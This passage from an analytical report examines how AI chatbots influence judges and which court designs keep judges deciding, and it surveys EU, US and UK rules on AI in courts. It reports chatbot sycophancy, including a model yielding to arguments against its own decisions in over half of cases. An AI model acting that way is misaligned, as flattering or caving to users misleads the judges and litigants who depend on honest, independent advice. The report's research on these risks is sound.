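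The model also shows what happens to differences between judges who all use this chatbot. If another judge starts at 48 months, the two are 24 months apart. With s at 0, they end 16.8 months apart, or 70% of the original gap. With s at 0.8, they end 22.56 months apart, or 94%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight of advice | Sentence, s = 0 | Gap remaining, s = 0 | Sentence, s = 0.8 | Gap remaining, s = 0.8 |
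|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.4 months | 80% | 24.48 months | 96% |
| 0.3 | 27.6 months | 70% | 24.72 months | 94% |
| 0.4 | 28.8 months | 60% | 24.96 months | 92% |
| 0.55 | 30.6 months | 45% | 25.32 months | 89% |

Sycophancy matters more here than the exact weight a judge gives the chatbot's advice. A judge who gives the sycophantic chatbot a weight of 0.55 moves less than one who gives the independent chatbot a weight of 0.2.

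Agreement and influence also move in opposite directions. At a weight of 0.3, the final sentence is 8.4 months from the independent chatbot's advice but 1.68 months from the sycophantic chatbot's. A court that measured only agreement would conclude the sycophantic chatbot had more influence, although it moved the sentence by less than a month.

### A check against real conversations

An experiment on charitable giving allows a rough estimate of s. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

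When the researchers put the choice to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the charity all £97 in each of 20 attempts. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average. People who received no advice gave an average of £30.40. If we take £30.40 as J and £97 as M, s is about 0.9.

With a weight of 0.4, the model predicts that an independent GPT-5.5 would have raised the average donation to about £57. With s at 0.9, it predicts a rise of less than £3. People who talked to GPT-5.5 gave an average of £25.80, which wasn't significantly different from what the group without advice gave. This result is strong evidence against the large rise, but it does not support the small one.

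The estimate of 0.9 is also uncertain because GPT-5.5 may suggest moderate amounts to everyone in conversation. Comparing each suggestion with that person's first figure would help distinguish this tendency from sycophancy. In court, s could be much lower because the chatbot would have a statute to apply, which it doesn't when discussing a donation. Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 followed the law in every run when it had full briefs, though nobody was arguing with it.

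### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the confidence that a judge may gain from a chatbot's agreement. Suppose s is 1, so the judge stays at 24 months, and the defense lawyer then argues for 12. A judge who gave that argument a weight of 0.4 would reduce the sentence to 19.2 months. If the chatbot's agreement has made the judge surer, and the weight falls to 0.2, the sentence is 21.6 months, so the agreement has added 2.4 months. Maier and colleagues didn't find clear evidence of such an effect. Average confidence was 82.7 after talking to GPT-5.5 and 78.7 without advice, a difference that could be due to chance, and confidence was just as high after talking to a person.

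The model also assumes that the judge forms a view before seeing anything from the chatbot. Suppose the judge first reads a chatbot's summary that leaves out a mitigating fact, and therefore starts at 30 months instead of 24. With w at 0.3 and s at 0.8, the final sentence is 30.36 months. The formula attributes 0.36 months of that to the chatbot, which actually added 6.36 months.

The weight may also differ between judges. *Receiving other people's advice* reports that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. The judges with the most unusual sentences might therefore move the smallest share of the way towards the chatbot's answer, although they are the ones a court would most like to move. People also use advice in different ways, which Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examine in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. If every judge starts at 24 months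 and the chatbot suggests 36, the average sentence is 27.6 months whether every judge moves 30% of the way or three in ten adopt the chatbot's answer outright and the rest ignore it.

Lawyers may also adapt to judges' use of chatbots. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an adviser who expects a client to consult an AI with a different view should exaggerate in the opposite direction from the AI, and should exaggerate more when the consultation is more likely. For example, a defense lawyer who expects the judge's chatbot to recommend 36 months might ask for a shorter sentence than she thinks is right.

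### Four predictions

The model predicts that judges will end up closer to a sycophantic chatbot's advice than to an independent one's, but will move less from their own first views. Researchers could test this by recording judges' first views on invented cases, then randomly assigning each judge one of two chatbots that have the same views of their own but differ in sycophancy. The prediction fails if judges with the more sycophantic chatbot move at least as far as the others. Under the model, greater trust in the sycophantic chatbot couldn't make up for its smaller influence. A chatbot with s at 0.8 would need a weight of 1.5 to move judges as far as an independent chatbot with a weight of 0.3, which means judges would have to move well past its advice.

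A shared chatbot should also reduce the differences between judges' sentences less when each judge talks to it freely than when they all read the same answer from it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides weak evidence for this. In that study, people talked to an LLM about a dilemma and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with the messages they had received than with those the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma, but the study detected no convergence between participants. The prediction is wrong if free conversation narrows the gap between lenient and strict judges as much as a fixed answer does.

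The evidence on blame suggests that judges will follow a recommendation to release more often when it comes from an official chatbot and goes on the record. A trial could give all judges the same advice from the same court chatbot and tell a random half that the case file will show the chatbot's recommendation. If both halves release defendants at the same rate, protection from blame probably matters much less for chatbots than it seems to for risk scores.

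The last prediction, which is less certain, is that chatbots will probably change the reasons in rulings more than the results, because judges can borrow an argument for a decision they have already made. To test this, researchers would need to compare the outcomes and written reasons of judges with and without a chatbot. The prediction would fail if the chatbot clearly changed who was released or how long sentences were, but the reasons given by judges who used it resembled its answers no more than those given by judges without it.

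## Which designs keep the judge deciding?

The best-supported design gives the AI a narrow task and links each answer to the page of the court file that supports it. Written warnings, which Wisconsin's highest court requires for one risk tool, have performed worst. Researchers have tested very few designs on judges, so most of this evidence comes from law students and laypeople.

A good design helps a judge reject bad advice and still accept good advice. Some studies show only that people followed bad advice less often, which would also happen if they ignored the tool.

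### Written warnings

In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, and the judge relied partly on them in sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using a secret formula based on group data had denied him an accurate and individual sentence.

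The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. According to *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must include five warnings:

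- The company keeps its method of calculating the scores secret.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can't identify which individuals are high-risk.
- No study has checked the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers designed it for decisions made after sentencing.

According to the comment, these warnings don't help a judge work out how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that a score of 8 may be unreliable still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 3. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS.

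Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, reports that the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simplifying the language or adding that the predictions were not very accurate made no difference.

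A warning could change beliefs without changing decisions. For example, someone who would jail any defendant with an estimated risk above 40% will still jail one if a warning lowers their estimate from 60% to 50%.

Participants followed the advice less when the researchers added strong graphic warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth, so the stronger warnings were counterproductive. Judges might respond differently, though they would see the same five warnings in file after file and could soon stop reading them.

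Warnings may work somewhat better for chatbots. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked. Disclaimers cost almost nothing, but a court that relies on them may wrongly think it has solved the problem.

### Explanations

Explanations often make bad advice more convincing, although a judge who spots a faulty reason can reject the conclusion. Yacoby and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Bansal and colleagues and by Jacobs and colleagues, in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

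Those studies used older kinds of AI, but LLMs can have the same effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional LLM. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as the LLM:

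| What people saw | When the LLM was right | When the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared. This is a problem for courts because a chatbot that cites its sources normally explains its answer as well.

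Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the LLM was wrong, 65% of people who saw only its answer were likely to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the main advantages of a chatbot over a risk score, and a persuasive first answer can make people less likely to ask them.

Two newer studies are more encouraging about explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with an LLM's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone. They also rejected wrong advice more often with the explanations, though still less than half the time. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase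 over-reliance.

The results probably differ because some answers were easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test the reasoning. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. By contrast, 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never clicked on a source. Explanations seem safer when the evidence is close at hand and people look at it.

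### Links to the evidence

A judge can check an answer by reading the source it links to. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source when the LLM was wrong got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more. The links in the experiment also led to real, mostly relevant pages, which LLMs don't always provide.

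*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar benefit for claims about data. When claims came with citations, people rated correct ones as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate.

A judge can't tell from links what an answer leaves out. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes testing AI tools on a Texas voting-rights case he had tried as a federal judge. The case had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He asked one tool, Merlin, to describe how voters cast a ballot from their car. Within seconds it produced a long summary with links to the testimony of several witnesses. An intern had summarized one witness's account of the same process.

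The intern's summary mentions that it can take 45 minutes or more. Merlin's summary, as Rodriguez prints it, omits the wait but includes testimony that voting this way is as secure as voting indoors. A judge could click on every link without learning about the delay.

A good interface may also make readers feel that they understand more than they do. *JudgmentLens* (2026) describes a tool that helps people read court judgments and trace statements to their sources. The 16 non-experts in its study worked faster with the tool and felt they understood the judgments better, but their scores on comprehension questions didn't reliably improve.

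### Deciding first

If judges record a provisional decision before they see any advice, a chatbot's number or draft can't anchor that decision. Other designs delay the advice or show it only if the judge asks. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such designs reduce over-reliance on AI, but adds that they don't make people better at telling when to rely on it.

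An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge and a chatbot disagree in 35 cases, and the chatbot is right in 20 of them:

| How the judge responds | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 60% of the advice, right or wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Pauses, then follows 20% of the advice, right or wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pauses, then follows 60% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 12 | 3 | 9 |

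The pause cuts over-reliance from 9 cases to 3 in both of the lower rows. But it improves the judge's decisions overall only if it makes the judge more selective, and worsens them if it just makes the judge more stubborn.

Deciding first therefore protects the judge's view from the chatbot's influence even when that view is wrong. A judge who has already decided to detain someone may then ask the chatbot to justify detention, as judges do in Shenzhen, and become more certain.

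One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study learned that the changes described in an explanation of the PSA were hypothetical. The judge kept the original decision and said, "I'd just even be more firmly convinced I was right," although nothing on the screen was evidence for that decision.

Anchoring comes from seeing the advice too early, while reinforcement comes mostly from what the judge asks afterwards. A court could try to prevent both with these steps:

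1. The judge reads the file and writes down a provisional decision, along with a fact that would change it.
2. The judge gives the chatbot the facts without revealing that decision, and asks for the strongest case on each side.
3. The judge returns to the file to check any new point, then decides.

For example, a judge might write "detain, unless he had a good reason for missing court". If the chatbot then points to a hospital letter, the judge has already accepted that such a letter matters.

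No study appears to have tested this sequence on judges. Writing the note could make the judge more committed to the first decision, so the note should probably stay private until the judge has ruled. Even one minute of writing is a lot in a hearing that lasts four to six minutes.

### Advice at the right moment

A tool could also give advice only when the advice is likely to improve the person's decision. Noti and Chen (2022) built such an algorithm in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with it than with constant advice.

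The approach could spare judges many unnecessary interruptions, but a judge who knows that the tool usually flags mistakes may treat the absence of a warning as approval, even when the tool has missed one.

For legal work, the most useful evidence on timing comes from a trial at the University of Minnesota. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups, which completed the same four tasks:

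| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the law to a client's case | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that analysis | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The early-AI group did no worse on the questions answered from memory, though the researchers had expected early AI use to weaken students' understanding. The group also wrote better analyses of the client's case, a task neither group did with AI. The summaries it had written with AI were 50% to 70% better than the comparison group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*.

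In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributes the result to AI helping students understand the law. He says the advantage in the later analysis disappears after accounting for the quality of the first summary. But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their summaries while writing the analysis, so the early-AI group may have done better partly because it had better notes. The trial is good evidence that early help did no short-term harm, but weaker evidence that it improved students' own reasoning.

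These students also had more safeguards than a judge using a chatbot usually has. The researchers gave them all the relevant sources and told them to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them, and ask follow-up questions.

In the final task, students who used AI to revise their analyses tended to improve weaker ones but often made stronger ones slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students, with only 20 minutes left, accepted changes that made their writing less precise. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because some of the highest first scores were probably lucky and would have fallen on a second grading. Nobody revised without AI, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

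The researchers' advice to avoid AI when rushed or tired seems sensible for judges, although that is when they will most want help. A judge can also use AI early and still decide first, as long as they ask it only about the law and form a view of the case alone.

### Highlights or summaries

The form of the help matters as well as the timing. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting saved time but AI summaries didn't. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those who had only highlighting.

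More assistance can therefore be less useful. Highlighting also keeps the original text in front of the reader, who can notice an important sentence that the software missed. With a summary, the reader would have to go back to the document to find it.

The choice of which words to highlight can affect how quickly people check an AI summary. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the time per complaint fell from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

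### Narrow tasks

The strongest evidence for any design in a court setting comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a contest. The court's attorneys have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on each request. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

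They built an assistant that checks one requirement at a time:

1. It finds the pages of the file most likely to matter.
2. An LLM picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
3. The software looks for each one in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The LLM recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and cites the passages that remain.

The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students who had it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and worked 26% faster. Both groups worked from the same checklist, so the difference came from the assistant.

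The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some that students working alone would probably have avoided. When they had to check who had owned the debt, they caught only half of the defective cases, with or without the assistant. There were only six such cases, so this figure is very rough. The students had ten minutes per case, and court staff with four minutes might check less carefully.

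The design probably works because a quotation is much quicker to check than to find. A judge can read the quoted page and see whether it contains proof of the last payment, but can't check in the same way whether a defendant is too dangerous to release.

Narrow tools also make it harder for judges to change their approach. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. Adopting it could require the court to revise the assistant and test it again. Worledge and colleagues consider this kind of lock-in an unsolved problem.

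Narrowing a question can also build the judge's view into it. Rodriguez first asked Merlin for a full opinion on whether a restriction on paid canvassing violated free speech, but only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant. His second request was much more specific, and he found the result impressive. In that request, he asked for examples of witnesses' confusion and for facts showing how the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not for evidence that it hadn't.

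This did no harm, because Rodriguez had already published his own ruling when he ran the test, and he says he doesn't use AI to draft orders. A judge who made the same request before deciding could mistake a list of facts favoring one side for a neutral summary of the evidence.

### Arguing the other side

A chatbot could criticize the judge's draft or argue against it instead of recommending a decision. Rodriguez suggests using AI to question a finished draft, and his staff use a tool called Clearbrief to check how well cited sources support each sentence.

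The best test of two-sided advice is a small study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people an LLM's answers to difficult science and math problems, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers as correct, compared with 58.0% for people who also saw an argument for the answer and 46.9% for people who saw arguments for and against it. People who saw both sides also accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, so they weren't simply more suspicious.

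Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's judgment. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers. With so few judgments, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations is uncertain.

Courts already rely on hearing both sides, which makes the idea more plausible for law than it looks from these numbers alone. Suttle and Lillis also found that two-sided arguments largely removed sycophancy when an LLM was the judge. But judges would have more to read, and a chatbot asked for objections will produce some even when the draft is right. A judge who gets ten weak objections to every draft will probably stop reading them.

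It may also matter whether the chatbot lists objections or rewrites the text. In Minnesota, some strong analyses became less precise when students revised them with AI help. If a chatbot only lists objections, the judge has to decide what to change and how to word it. Nobody seems to have compared the two in an experiment with judges.

### Training

Training could teach judges to ask neutral questions, open the sources and recognize common errors. Schwarcz argues that lawyers already have many of the right habits because they learn to probe vague answers and raise counterarguments. That may be true, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a good explanation can make people feel they have nothing left to ask.

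Practice with AI output that contains mistakes might help judges keep checking it. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. But students who check more are more likely to discover fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first. Courts could test whether practice helps by planting errors in exercises for some judges and not others, then testing both groups on new cases.

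The same research tested LLMs on Indian contract law and found that they did well on established principles but were confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes in up to 31.7% of answers. Judges could learn to check whether the law has changed since the precedents a chatbot relies on. But lessons about one model's flaws can soon be out of date. The Minnesota trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already replaced by the time the results came out.

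Studies of judges give little reason to rely on training alone. In a study by Yacoby and colleagues, extra coaching didn't help judges use explanations of the PSA. In Pakistan, training made judges use JudgeGPT much more, but greater use doesn't show that they used it well.

### Records and reasons

A record of the judge's questions and the chatbot's answers would let others see what advice the judge received. If it also included the judge's provisional decision, researchers could estimate the weight of advice and find out whether some judges always follow the chatbot's recommendations. Without the provisional decision, they could see only whether the judge and the chatbot agreed.

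Courts could also require judges to give reasons whether they follow the advice or depart from it. Rules often require reasons only for departures, as they do for Virginia's pretrial officers. This makes it easier to agree with the advice. Requiring reasons in both cases would remove that advantage.

Wisconsin's rule goes further by requiring judges, under *Loomis*, to explain which factors other than the score support the sentence. Those factors should be sufficient without the score. This safeguard is more demanding than the five warnings, but *State v. Loomis* expresses doubt that judges can avoid being influenced by a number they have seen. A judge who gave a longer sentence because of the score could probably still find other reasons for it afterwards.

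An LLM makes such a rule much easier to satisfy because it can list independent-sounding factors in seconds. A short note in the judge's own words would be harder to fake than a polished page. The note could name the advice the judge accepted and the evidence in the file that supports it.

A design that adds one minute per case would take up to 500 hours a year at the Los Angeles court, which sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year to its staff for review. Judges who dislike having their questions recorded might also switch to a private chatbot, which would leave the court with a misleading log. No experiment seems to have tested whether logging queries, or requiring judges to give reasons for following advice, changes how they decide.

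### Ranking the evidence

The designs are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one improves decisions, or saves time without making decisions worse. The order in the middle is debatable because the studies used very different tasks.

| Design | Best evidence | Tested on judges? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow tasks with linked evidence | 66 law students were faster and more accurate | No |
| 2. Linked sources for general questions | 308 laypeople accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones | No |
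| 3. Early help and highlighting | Two trials with law students found gains in quality or speed | No |
| 4. Explanations | Results conflict, and depend on how easily people can check the answer | Yes, on eight judges, who misread or ignored them |
| 5. Arguments on both sides | A small experiment found a benefit that could be due to chance | No |
| 6. Deciding first and other pauses | Less over-reliance, but no better use of advice overall | Partly, with mixed results |
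| 7. Training | Almost no evidence about its effect on decisions | Yes, but mainly its effect on how judges use AI |
| 8. Query logs and reasons for following advice | No experiments found | No |
| 9. Warnings | 878 people made the same bail decisions with them | No |

A fairly large experiment found that warnings didn't work, so they rank below designs that nobody has tested. Logs and reasons could be much better than their rank suggests.

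The "partly" for deciding first refers to Liu and Li's experiment on whether LLM-written reasons reinforce a decision a judge has already made. The experiment did not compare judges who decided first with judges who saw the advice first. That comparison would be fairly easy to run with invented cases, some with deliberately wrong advice, and would show whether deciding first makes judges more selective about advice or only more stubborn.

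## Who answers for a ruling shaped by a chatbot?

The judge who signs a ruling is legally responsible for it, even if a chatbot wrote every word. The losing side can appeal or file a complaint, but neither remedy works well if nobody knows the judge used a chatbot, and few rules clearly require judges to disclose it.

### Four conditions for responsibility

A signature settles who is responsible on paper. Meaningful human responsibility has four conditions:

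1. The judge knows the grounds of the ruling and could explain them without the draft.
2. The judge could have decided otherwise, and would have done so if the evidence had pointed the other way.
3. The judge had time to check the facts and the law that the ruling depends on.
4. Someone else can review the ruling and the judge's reasons for it.

The second half of condition 2 matters because every judge is free to reject advice, but a judge who would sign whichever draft appeared on the screen isn't using that freedom.

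Suppose three judges each order the detention of the 22-year-old with the pending charge. The first pastes his file into a chatbot, skims the order it drafts, and signs. The judge knows the result but not the grounds, has checked nothing, and would probably have signed an order for his release just as readily. A higher court can review the order, which satisfies one condition, but the judge meets none of the others. The judge has rubber-stamped the order, even if detention was the right decision.

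The second judge reads the file, decides to detain the defendant because he missed a court date, and then asks the chatbot for supporting reasons, much as judges do in Shenzhen. This judge made a real decision and could have decided otherwise. But the chatbot's order may rely on the pending charge and the risk score, which had little to do with the decision. The defense lawyer will then spend the appeal attacking those reasons and may never mention the hospital stay that explains the missed date. Judges gave reasons after the fact long before chatbots existed, but they or their staff had to work them out.

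The third judge asks a law clerk to read the file and draft the order. They discuss it for ten minutes, the clerk brings up the hospital letter, and the judge decides that the other facts outweigh it. This judge knows the grounds for the order and had a real chance to decide differently, although the clerk did most of the checking. If the judge had only skimmed the draft, this example would be little better than the first.

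### Isn't a chatbot just another law clerk?

Defenders of chatbots can argue that courts have long accepted help with drafting. Clerks, often recent law graduates, draft opinions that judges sign, and the parties never learn who wrote which sentences. Anyone who objects to a chatbot's draft has to explain why a clerk's is acceptable.

One reply is that a judge can question a clerk. If the judge asks why the draft leaves out the hospital letter, the clerk can admit to not having opened that part of the file. A chatbot asked the same question will write a new explanation, which may not describe how it produced the draft. It may also give in, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did more than half the time when Suttle and Lillis argued against its decisions. Links to the evidence reduce this problem, because the judge can check the file instead of asking whoever wrote the draft.

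Clerks also have a duty to keep cases confidential and stay out of any case in which they have a personal interest, and the judge can fire them. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges in the Sedona Conference Journal, adds that generative AI doesn't exercise judgment or discretion. Duties don't guarantee care, since the intern behind the faulty New Jersey opinion broke the rules of the judge's chambers by using ChatGPT. But a judge can supervise clerks and interns and discipline them if they fail in their duties.

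The most important difference between a clerk and a chatbot seems to be scale. A clerk with a wrong idea about bail law misleads one judge for a year or two, while a popular chatbot can give the same wrong idea to thousands of courts at once, including the court that hears the appeal.

Judges already sign rulings drafted by clerks, which is a good reason to think they need not write every word themselves. But signing a chatbot's draft without checking it would be wrong, just as it would be with a clerk's draft.

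The comparison also affects what a judge must tell the parties. Under the code of conduct for US federal judges, judges may consult their own staff in private, but they must notify the parties before getting written advice on the law from an outside expert. The aim is to prevent ex parte communication, in which a judge hears from someone about a case without both sides taking part. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* warns that local rules may require judges to disclose their use of AI for the same reason.

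The code predates chatbots, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot counts as staff or as an outside expert. A research tool inside the court's own system looks more like staff, while a public chatbot that a judge asks who should win the case looks more like an outside expert.

### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for AI in courts, though most don't apply yet. They cover uses the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced by Springlex, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

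A court can't avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by keeping a judge in charge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Act requires human involvement in systems that are already high-risk.

The European Commission gives examples of where the line falls:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
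|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | Improving the style of a judgment that the judge wrote |
| Analyzing the facts to find precedents and suggest how they apply | Searching a case-law database by keyword or area of law |
| Recommending whether a court should admit a claim | Sorting claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |

One of the exempt tools resembles the kind some judges already use to critique their drafts. It compares a finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address. It stays exempt only if it doesn't suggest answers. This limit is sensible because the judge has already decided and still has to work out what each omission means.

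These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Courts could read the Act differently, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with final authority.

The classification also depends on a system's intended purpose, and developers of general chatbots don't usually offer them as tools for judges. The Act partly deals with this by treating anyone who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use as its provider, with a provider's duties. A court that officially adopts a general chatbot to draft judgments could fall under that rule. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a judge who quietly enters a case into a personal account.

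### What the EU will require, and when

For high-risk systems, Recital 61 of the Act states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals explain a law but don't create duties, which come from the articles.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

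This covers part of what responsibility requires. A judge with such a tool could decide against its advice, and should know when to distrust it. But the article doesn't require the judge to check any particular answer, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment with warnings suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties that courts using these systems will have of their own. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" arguably includes enough time to check, though the article doesn't mention time. Courts must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Many appeals take longer, so a court that kept logs for only six months could delete the evidence before a higher court asked for it.

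A person harmed by such a decision can also demand an explanation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives the wording, which covers the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. This is probably the most useful right in the Act for someone who suspects that a chatbot shaped a ruling.

The main duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the administration of justice among the areas where the new date is December 2, 2027. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the Act generally applies to systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool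 before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have nearly three more years to comply.

It is unclear whether a litigant can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places this right in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in Chapter III.

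National authorities will enforce the rules for courts. The amendment gives the EU's central AI Office sole authority over many systems that run on their developer's own model, but not over justice tools. The Act also forbids national authorities to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity, so an inspector can examine the software much more easily than a judge's use of it in a pending case.

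### American guidance

Federal judges in the United States have advice on using AI rather than rules. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that it sent to the whole federal judiciary on July 31, 2025. The guidance cautions against delegating core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and recommends extreme caution when using it for novel legal questions. According to the guidance, users are accountable for any work they do with AI and should independently verify everything it produces. The guidance recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

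The Administrative Office calls these "suggestions" and mentions no way of checking whether judges follow them. It enclosed explanations from the two judges who had withdrawn faulty rulings. In both cases, lawyers had spotted the mistakes. A judge who delegated a whole decision to a chatbot that got the citations right would probably escape notice.

Binding federal rules on judges' use of AI don't look close. The proposals the Administrative Office described in 2025 concerned AI-generated evidence, not judges' own use. Even that kind of work has slowed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the judiciary's rule-making project on AI.

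California requires courts to adopt a policy on generative AI unless they prohibit it. But the rule covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, as Hill (2025) explained to the state's Judicial Council in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*. A separate standard covers their work on cases, but it is only a recommendation. The binding rule therefore omits the work in which a chatbot could most affect a ruling. New York's policy has no such gap, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. It applies to all judges and staff, including on personal devices they use for official work.

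Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) starts from the principle that only judicial officers hold judicial authority. It accepts AI help with routine administrative orders, summaries of briefs and depositions, and legal research if the tool's sources are good enough. The list is reasonable, but a judge can keep to it and still lose control of the decision, because a summary that leaves out a hospital letter can determine the outcome of a bail case.

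### England, Colombia, Pakistan and the UN

England and Wales have had guidance on AI for judges since December 2023, and it has been revised several times. It makes judges personally responsible for material that goes out in their name. It advises them not to use chatbots for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify independently. But it notes that judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so it creates no general duty to disclose chatbot use. Ireland's guidelines also caution against relying on AI for legal analysis, according to Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026).

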